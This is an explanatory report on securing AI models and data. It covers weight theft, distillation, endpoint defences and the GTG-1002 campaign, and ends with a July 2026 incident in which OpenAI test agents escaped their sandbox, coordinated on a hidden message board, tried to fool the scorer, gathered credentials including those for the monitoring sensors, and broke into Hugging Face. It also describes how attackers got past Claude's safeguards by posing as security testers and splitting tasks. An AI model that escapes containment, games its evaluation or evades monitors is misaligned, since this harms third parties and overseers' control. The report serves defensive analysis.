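These measures fail if someone can carry the weights out, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The draft itself requires physical transport for large transfers between weight zones. The drives must be encrypted and guarded, and an enemy who steals one still needs the key. Physical transport would make training a single model across distant sites very slow, which Thiergart and colleagues list as one of the main open questions.

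The limit also depends on the model being much larger than its output. A missile classifier with 100 million weights of two bytes each takes up only 200 megabytes and could be stolen in 27 minutes at 1 megabit per second. If it normally issues 1,000 reports a day of 200 bytes each, limiting its output to that amount would stretch the theft to 1,000 days. But a real missile attack could produce far more reports than a normal day, and the limit would then delay warnings. Allowing ten times the normal traffic cuts the theft to 100 days, so the owner has to choose between protecting the weights and leaving capacity for warnings in a crisis.

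A fine-tuned version of a public model has a similar weakness. A thief can legally download the public model and needs to steal only the changes, which may also be a few hundred megabytes.

Research results are smaller still. A 200-kilobyte file containing one of the cryptographic attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping secret would pass through the same link in 1.6 seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that new methods are also harder to contain because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a casual conversation. It recommends compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the part needed for their work.

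Stolen methods can be valuable even without the model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years behind needs 2³ = 8 times as much computing power for the same result, and stealing the newer methods would close that gap.

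### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. According to Proto Thema, the rating comes from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at SL3.

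Anthropic had already admitted part of this in its risk report of August 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, and added that no leading AI developer had reached the required level. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating because a company has little reason to make its own security look worse than it is, although the remark about its competitors is harder to check.

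Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Proto Thema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

AI tools add a layer of security only if attackers haven't compromised them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that defenders must first establish that their AI systems are sound, or relying on them will make matters worse. He reports that the share of companies with AI-powered security management rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024.

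For armed forces that use these companies' models, the rating means that a capable state might be able to steal the weights. A ministry can put its own copy on a classified network with much better protection, but the company still has the original, and a thief will go for the copy that is easiest to reach. The ministry's fine-tuning and secret documents stay safe if it keeps them on its own network, but the enemy could still use the stolen original to practise attacks that might also work on the ministry's version.

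### Slower research and government help

Companies could improve their security faster, but it would slow their research. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection has real economic costs, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. The SL5 draft, for example, requires every terminal on the protected network to be in a secure area that only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort. A company would have to give hundreds of researchers the strictest vetting or pay others to accompany them all day.

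Thiergart and colleagues avoid some of the delay by allowing quick experiments outside the weight zones, on isolated machines with limited privileges. The rules would most affect researchers who need the weights themselves, for example to study what happens inside a model.

If the measures slow a company's research by 10%, after two years it will be about two and a half months behind where it would have been, and a competitor that skipped them will have pulled ahead. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country, so the company has too little reason to pay to prevent it. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such rules would keep American companies from falling behind each other because of security, but they could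 still fall behind developers abroad.

Government can also supply things that companies can't buy. It has classified intelligence about which hackers are targeting companies, and it can run deeper background checks than a private employer. Thiergart and colleagues mention NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories, both normally open only to the government and its contractors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures for protecting research methods at the top two security levels may be impossible without government help.

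Government involvement does not guarantee security, however. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Government involvement would also give officials more influence over whom the companies hire and what they publish, which could drive away some of the researchers whose work it is meant to protect.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

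The US government has begun to write its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026, compares AI data centres with the supercomputers used in science. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management, so that later guidelines can address the threats to each. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not written for AI training, a gap that the NIST work fills.

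The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain to a related project. Most of the work that the SL5 draft says must start years in advance is in those areas, so a company that waits for complete official guidance before planning a building could lose time.

The draft is voluntary for companies, and NIST guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. The guidelines can still become binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says the final version may be incorporated into federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A defence ministry that buys access to a commercial model could likewise write the security level it needs into the contract.

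### Copying without a break-in

An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, he sends the model many questions, records its answers and trains his own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The copy is imperfect and the attacker needs his own computers to train it, but he can collect the answers with the same access as any paying customer.

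A limit on outgoing data gives little protection against the theft of text. At 1 megabit per second, a billion tokens of text (about 4 gigabytes) can be transferred in nine hours, whereas a terabyte of model weights takes 93 days.

In September 2026 CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises their advisory, in which the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. By mid-2026 Z.AI had allegedly used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies also challenge DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it excludes the real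 cost of the distilled data.

According to CyberScoop, the advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy. The published totals aren't enough to determine how much of their progress comes from distillation. A few billion tokens are a tiny part of the trillions in a typical training set, but a small number of well-chosen examples can have a large effect in fine-tuning. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful.

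American companies block access from China, so the requests reportedly pass through resellers called transfer stations, which hide the requests' origin. The operators also spread their requests over many accounts. According to Fox News, Anthropic had alleged earlier in the year that Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fake accounts. Under hypothetical limits of 100 requests a day per account and 1,000 tokens per answer, that many accounts could still collect 2.4 billion tokens a day. Per-account limits, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, are therefore weak unless the company can identify accounts run by the same operator.

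The advisory lists several warning signs. An account may be active around the clock without the pauses of a human user, or reach its maximum usage soon after it opens. Groups of accounts may act in coordination, or their identifying details may suddenly change. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and want companies to share such signs with one another, because a campaign spread over several providers can look harmless to each one.

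Honest customers can show the same signs. Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that each of the methods it describes for extracting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

fake accounts flagged: 24,000 × 0.9 = 21,600

honest accounts flagged: 9,976,000 × 0.01 = 99,760

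More than four out of five flagged accounts would be honest, so blocking them all would be a poor response.

The agencies suggest milder measures for suspected cases. A company can show less of the model's reasoning, vary the style of the answers or quietly switch the account to a weaker model. It can also add controlled noise to the output, though this makes the answers less accurate. Once the company has confirmed that an account is malicious, it can alter the answers without telling the operator.

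Secret changes to a model's responses are risky for a defence contractor whose software runs day and night, because its engineers may not realise that the answers have got worse. The advisory asks companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they make such changes. Military customers would need the same notice, or a separate service whose accounts the company has verified in advance.

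A missile classifier on a closed network is much less exposed, since an enemy can't open an account to query it. The enemy could stage decoy launches and watch how the defenders react, but each test would be expensive and reveal little. Distillation matters more for frontier models held as strategic assets. Just Security argues that the US government has its own interest in stopping it, because the copied abilities could end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems. A White House memo from April 2026 warned that distillation can strip away a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

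China's embassy in Washington called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and TechRadar quotes it as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Both replies came before the September advisory, so they don't address its details. The accusing companies compete with the Chinese ones and benefit from restrictions on them, but Anthropic gave specific grounds, including linked internet addresses and traffic unlike that of normal customers. The evidence that Beijing knew is weaker, and the agencies say only that this is likely.

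## Endpoint protection tested by an insider and by AI-run espionage

A laptop or terminal used to work with a model or its data has to display the material in readable form. An intruder who takes over the device can read whatever its user can, and a dishonest user doesn't need to break in. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied the company's AI secrets from a laptop he was entitled to use. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 attacked from outside and used an AI model to do most of the work.

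### What each control can detect

The oldest form of endpoint protection compares files with a list of malware signatures. A malware signature is the hash of a known malicious program or a sequence of bytes typical of it, and is unrelated to digital signatures. The check is fast and causes few false alarms, but it misses new malware.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software relies more on behaviour. The operating system notifies it whenever a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection, and it forwards these events to a central server that searches them for suspicious combinations. Suppose one session in a million on a ministry's laptops belongs to an intruder. In one session, a text document starts a command program, which happens 50 times as often in intruders' sessions as in honest ones. The program reads 3,000 files in a minute (100 times as often) and contacts an address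 that no other laptop has used (200 times). If these invented figures are independent of one another, the odds that this is an intruder are

1/1,000,000 × 50 × 100 × 200 = 1,

or fifty-fifty. The most suspicious of the three signs would have given odds of only 1 in 5,000 on its own.

An allow-list lets a device run only approved programs. It blocks malware that nobody has identified yet, but not the misuse of an approved program. In a device identity check, a server releases data only after the device proves that it holds a secret key, usually stored in a chip. A thief who has only the password then can't log in from another computer. Data loss prevention software inspects what leaves the device or the network. If something looks wrong, the security team can isolate the device by cutting every connection except the one they use to examine it.

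| Control | When a program starts | When it reads files | When it sends them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Blocks it if it is on the list | No effect | No effect |
| Behavioural detection | Records what started it | Records which files and how fast | Records the destination and amount |
| Allow-list | Blocks it unless approved | No effect | No effect, unless destinations also need approval |
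| Device identity check | No effect | Server refuses files to unknown devices | No effect |
| Data loss prevention | No effect | May log access to marked files | Checks the content or label and may block it |
| Isolation | Program can keep running | Files on the device stay readable | Cuts the connection |

EDR software is also a risk, because it runs with extensive privileges on every machine. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who controlled such updates could cause similar crashes deliberately.

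### Why encryption does not protect a compromised device

Suppose an officer reads launch reports on a terminal with an end-to-end encrypted link to a radar station. The terminal holds the key and decrypts each report to display it. Malware that controls the operating system can copy the report from memory, capture the screen or request older reports in the officer's name. It can also alter a report after the terminal checks its signature, so the officer reads a false one.

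The intruder does all this without breaking the cipher, so a stronger cipher wouldn't help. A device identity check wouldn't help either, because the requests come from the right device.

### How Ding copied the documents

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that makes graphics processors run efficiently in its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), in May 2022 he started copying material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company MacBook. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads continued until 2 May 2023.

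Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Google had many of the usual controls. It identified every device before letting it onto the network, required a second login factor and logged file transfers. Data loss prevention software monitored some of the data going in and out. Another system compared badge scans with login locations and raised an alarm if an employee seemed to be in two places at once.

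Copying and pasting got around the monitoring. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that this removed the information identifying Google as the author. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the government's allegation that copying the material into Notes and converting it to PDF evaded the data loss prevention systems. Software that checks for a label or a file's origin finds neither in a new PDF, even if all the text is confidential.

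The theft was also slow. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents over 346 days, an average of fewer than four a day, although he did so in batches. None of the steps was unusual for an engineer, so each would barely change the odds in the calculation above.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, which Google had not yet found.

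Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity. The search revealed his uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them made 587 days earlier. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China.

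The evidence was therefore in the logs all along, but nobody searched them thoroughly until a public talk gave Google a reason to. Locking the laptop could not recover the documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding had downloaded them to his own computer after signing the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned.

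A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The case is weak evidence of state espionage, but it shows how much one employee could take. Ding's lawyers said he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

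On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. That sentence may not discourage someone who hopes to start a valuable company with what he takes.

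### Which control could have stopped him

The simplest safeguard would have been to let company laptops upload files only to approved accounts. This is harder than it sounds for Google, because employees' personal cloud accounts run on the same service as the company's own, so the software has to check which account receives the file, not just the web address. The rule would have blocked Ding's uploads whatever the files contained or looked like.

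He could still have photographed his screen. At ten seconds a page, 14,000 pages would take 39 hours, which is feasible over a year. But photographs are harder to search than text, and a colleague might have noticed.

Google could also have compared the text itself. One method hashes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a confidential document. A page of 500 words has 493 such runs, and changing one word alters at most eight of them, so a pasted copy with one word changed still matches almost completely. Someone can defeat this check by translating or encrypting the text first, and the check does not work on diagrams. Stock phrases that appear in many documents also cause false alarms.

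Giving fewer people access would have reduced the damage. Prosecutors said Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs required them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026). It also argued that Google labelled documents inconsistently, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports, which would weaken any control that relies on labels. The jury evidently found Google's precautions legally reasonable, but that is a lower standard than stopping a determined insider. Ding worked on software for graphics processors, yet several categories of the stolen secrets concerned a different chip that Google designs itself, and stricter access limits might have kept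 those secrets from him.

A classified military network normally has no connection to personal cloud accounts, so Ding's method would fail there. But defence contractors also design sensors and software on ordinary company networks, where it could work. A limit on outgoing data would not stop document theft on either kind of network, because documents are much smaller than model weights.

### GTG-1002

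Anthropic disclosed the second case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

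Human operators chose the targets and connected the model to common hacking tools. The model then mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its value to intelligence services. The operators got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

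Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made four to six decisions per campaign, such as approving the move from scouting to breaking in. If staff time were the only limit, a team that did 10 to 20% of the work itself could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check the results. The model's reports often exaggerated findings and sometimes contained invented ones. They included passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

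Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 through suspicious activity on its own service rather than on the victims' machines. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Behavioural detection by an AI company would not work against a group that runs an openly available model on its own computers.

The published evidence is thin. Anthropic released no indicators of compromise, such as file hashes or internet addresses, which other organisations need to check whether the same group has attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission and said existing detection methods would probably catch the open-source tools involved. Others doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than honest security testers do. Anthropic also first reported that the campaign made thousands of requests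 per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% figure is therefore a company's estimate about its own product, and nobody outside has been able to check it. Such a story benefits a company that sells AI for cyber defence, but Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards failed and that its model made things up, which reflects badly on its product. The general claim that an AI model can carry out much of a break-in is more credible than the exact share, and tests on practice networks also support it.

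### Malware that calls a language model

The AI in GTG-1002 directed the attack from Anthropic's servers. Google's threat intelligence group has also found malware that contacts a language model from the victim's computer. Its *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 described PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian military intelligence group used against Ukraine. The program queried an openly available model for Windows commands to collect system details and copy documents, then ran those commands.

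The same report covered PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that security software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google found no sign that the program could yet break into a victim's network. In February 2026 the group reported on HONESTCUE, which requested code from Gemini and ran it in memory without saving the resulting program to disk.

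### Speed and variation

The main weakness of malware signatures is that malware can vary. If a program rewrote itself every hour on 1,000 infected machines, it would produce 24,000 versions a day, and a list of hashes would always be out of date. Signatures based on a typical sequence of bytes last longer, but only if the rewriting leaves that sequence unchanged.

Behavioural detection is harder to evade, because a rewritten program still has to read the documents and send them somewhere. But an attacker can also change the behaviour, by copying files more slowly or using the same tools as the victim's administrators. AI makes this easier, since the attacker can use a model to identify normal activity on a machine and imitate it. An intruder who succeeds looks like an authorised user doing ordinary things, much as Ding did.

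Allow-lists block every version of an unapproved program, however many an attacker produces. Their weak point is approved software that runs any instructions it receives, such as the command programs built into Windows. PROMPTSTEAL needed those programs and access to an outside model. A rule that lets a terminal contact only approved addresses would have stopped it, unless the attacker had installed a small model on the victim's machine.

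Speed matters most for isolation. Suppose an intruder usually needs an hour to get from the first machine to a second, and the security team needs 40 minutes to read the alert and isolate the first. If AI cuts the intruder's time to ten minutes, the team isolates the machine half an hour too late. Software that isolates it automatically within a minute would still be in time.

However, an attacker can exploit automatic isolation by faking an intrusion to make a warning centre disconnect its own displays. Automatic isolation is a sensible default for office laptops, but for a warning console, the crew should confirm the isolation first or have a second console ready on a separate system.

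Speed can also expose an attacker. A model that tries invented passwords causes many failed logins, and defenders can exploit this by planting decoys. If 20 of the 200 passwords stored on a server are fakes that no honest user would enter, an intruder who tries ten at random has about a 66% chance of trying at least one fake. A patient human or a better model might examine the passwords before trying any.

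### What AI gives the defender

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate. If 10,000 machines each cause one false alert a month, and each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 83 hours a day, or the work of more than ten people. An AI model that correctly dismissed nine in ten of these false alerts would reduce this to about one person's work. But if it also dismissed 5% of the real intrusions, nobody would investigate those.

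Most published figures on how well this works come from companies that sell the tools. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), a study by researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO and their partners, followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and technical data or to improve their writing. They asked for a direct verdict, such as whether an alert was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. They evidently found the model useful, but the study did not measure whether they caught more intruders.

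The evidence for automated software repair is better. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' systems had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The systems together found 54 of these and repaired 43, or 68% of those planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

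The systems had the source code, which the buyer of a radar may not have. A repair also has no effect until someone installs it. A company can update a laptop overnight, but a weapon may need months of testing first. If the repaired program is public, an attacker can use those months to compare the old and new versions and find the flaw. Faster repairs therefore help the defender less when installation is slow.

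Detection software also depends on staff acting on its alerts. In a 2024 report, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA described how its testers broke into a US critical infrastructure organisation. The organisation's EDR software detected only a few of the testers' malicious programs. It blocked one program sent by email, but staff did not read the alert. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection in the network itself.

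### Equipment that cannot run EDR

Many military computers cannot run EDR software. The controller that turns a radar antenna may have only a few megabytes of memory and must respond within milliseconds, so a background scan could make it miss a command. Its manufacturer may have certified one exact version of the software, and adding anything would void the certificate. EDR also needs a connection to its central server, which a submarine or missile often lacks.

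Allow-lists suit such equipment better than they suit office computers. A radar controller runs the same few programs for years, so the list is short and rarely changes. If the controller can't check programs against the list, the owner can at least store the approved software in memory that nobody can overwrite without opening the case, but this delays security updates because a technician has to visit every device.

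A one-way link, or data diode, protects a whole network. In a common design, one side has only a light transmitter and the other only a receiver, so data cannot flow back even if the software is flawed. The right direction for the link depends on which threat the owner fears more.

| Direction | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the protected network | Remote commands and malware coming in | Secrets leaking out |
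| Into the protected network | Secrets leaking out | Malware or false data coming in |

A radar station could send its tracks out through a data diode, so that an intruder at headquarters could not reach back into the radar. An archive of secret recordings could take in new data through a diode without releasing any. A diode does not suit a command link, which has to carry orders one way and confirmations the other.

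The receiver also can't request lost messages, so the sender has to send everything at least twice. If the cable is cut, every copy would be lost, so the receiver should raise an alarm when the regular messages stop.

People bypass one-way links to install updates or fix faults. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is widely believed to have reached isolated control computers on USB sticks. Staff should therefore scan drives on a separate machine and accept only signed software, although parts of Stuxnet carried valid signatures made with stolen keys.

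Where equipment can't monitor itself, a separate computer can monitor its network traffic through a tap that only copies data. This works well for control equipment because its traffic is much more regular than office traffic. If a controller receives the same three commands every second for years, a fourth stands out immediately. A model trained on the normal pattern can also detect subtler changes, such as a command arriving slightly late.

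The tap reveals only the size and timing of encrypted messages unless the owner gives the monitor the keys, which makes the monitor another machine worth attacking. The tap also misses malware that changes what a controller does without sending anything unusual. Stuxnet played recorded normal readings back to the operators while the centrifuges were failing. A separate sensor on the machine, such as a vibration meter with its own cable, would have shown them the problem.

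## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents acting without human direction broke into Hugging Face, the website where people share AI models. The agents had left a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on practice tasks. This case is better documented than GTG-1002 because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have all published accounts.

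### Who depends on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. Developers download a model, train it further for their own purposes and often publish the result, which others then build on. An intruder who replaced the weights of a popular model with a backdoored copy would therefore reach many people who had never visited the site.

Isolating a classified network would not protect armed forces from the altered model if a contractor built an image classifier on that model and installed it on the network.

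Attackers can also misuse the site without breaking in. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository published under OpenAI's name that researchers reasonably thought was genuine.

### From the first warnings to the reports

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
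| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and shuts it down; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system |
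| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads the company to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

### Why the agents did it

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these 198.

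In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

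Hugging Face thought the agents broke in to steal the test solutions, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to compute the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

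This explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that could already compute the flags had little need to steal them. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and some downloaded private test files. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face later toned down its claim about answer keys.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The team took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the team's report. The team did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

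Hugging Face could see none of this during the attack and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security suggests that the breach would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that found such an intruder in its command network might have to respond before it knew whether the cause was an enemy attack or a failed experiment.

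### What the agents reached and changed

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, by OpenAI's count. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, internal messaging and the company's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the internal network from outside.

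The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline. They also read some technical records of search queries.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces and verified that its published software was clean. The agents could have done more damage, because they held access tokens that let them write to 14 users' accounts. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The agents also altered a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never went into Hugging Face's software. OpenAI's report doesn't identify who closed the proposal, so the outcome is weak evidence that code review stopped it.

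The finding of "no evidence of tampering" also does not rule out tampering, because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions only from the records it could recover. The public models are still probably intact, since planting a backdoor in them would not have helped the agents with their test. A state that wanted to poison those models would have had a reason to plant one and hide the traces.

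### Alarms that did not stop the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system connected the separate signs of the intrusion. It then failed to alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the early probing was hard to recognise because each probe alone was too weak a sign to pass on to staff. The recovered actions averaged about 160 an hour over four and a half days, too many for staff to have examined each one by hand.

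Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, responders correctly traced suspicious network activity to the test but let the test continue, even though identifying the source did not make the activity harmless. The alert that led OpenAI to act came six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network.

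Both companies therefore had working detectors but were slow to decide how to respond to alerts. A detector limits how many attempts an attacker can make only if a person or program stops the attacker after an alert.

OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a breach is easier to detect when the monitor's designers already know what happened. This monitoring also works only on a company's own agents, because a defender usually can't read the reasoning of an enemy's agents.

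### One theft, two layers

Hugging Face's main database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that these limits blocked the agents, but that the agents reached a smaller internal database that held the five datasets.

The code repositories also had network restrictions, but the agents got past these. They had found a VPN key among the secrets stored in the clusters and used it to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's internal network. The login credentials and the network restrictions were nominally two layers, but they had a common cause of failure because an intruder could steal the keys to both from the same place.

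OpenAI had a similar weakness. On 19 July, agents on its network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting activity, but a deliberate attacker might try. Credentials for a monitoring system should be stored where the monitored machines cannot reach them.

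SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. It recommends giving each credential as few permissions as possible and making it expire quickly. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, goes further and advises organisations to revoke and replace tokens after every use. The agents found the 14 users' tokens in a public dataset. If those tokens had been set to expire after an hour, they would probably have stopped working before the agents found them.

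### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI is putting risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation and adding decoys that reveal an intruder. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents needed most of 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a one-hour response would be fast enough at that pace, provided staff meet the targets at weekends too.

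Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers, and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The model comes from Z.AI, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation two months later.

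A defence ministry can't send classified records to an outside service, so it needs a suitable model of its own before an attack. SANS also advises having a tested model ready instead of relying on a provider to grant an exception. A foreign model might have a backdoor, so a ministry that chooses one should run it on an isolated machine and check important findings by hand.

### The 32-step test network

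A single breach cannot show how often such attacks succeed, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to The Decoder.

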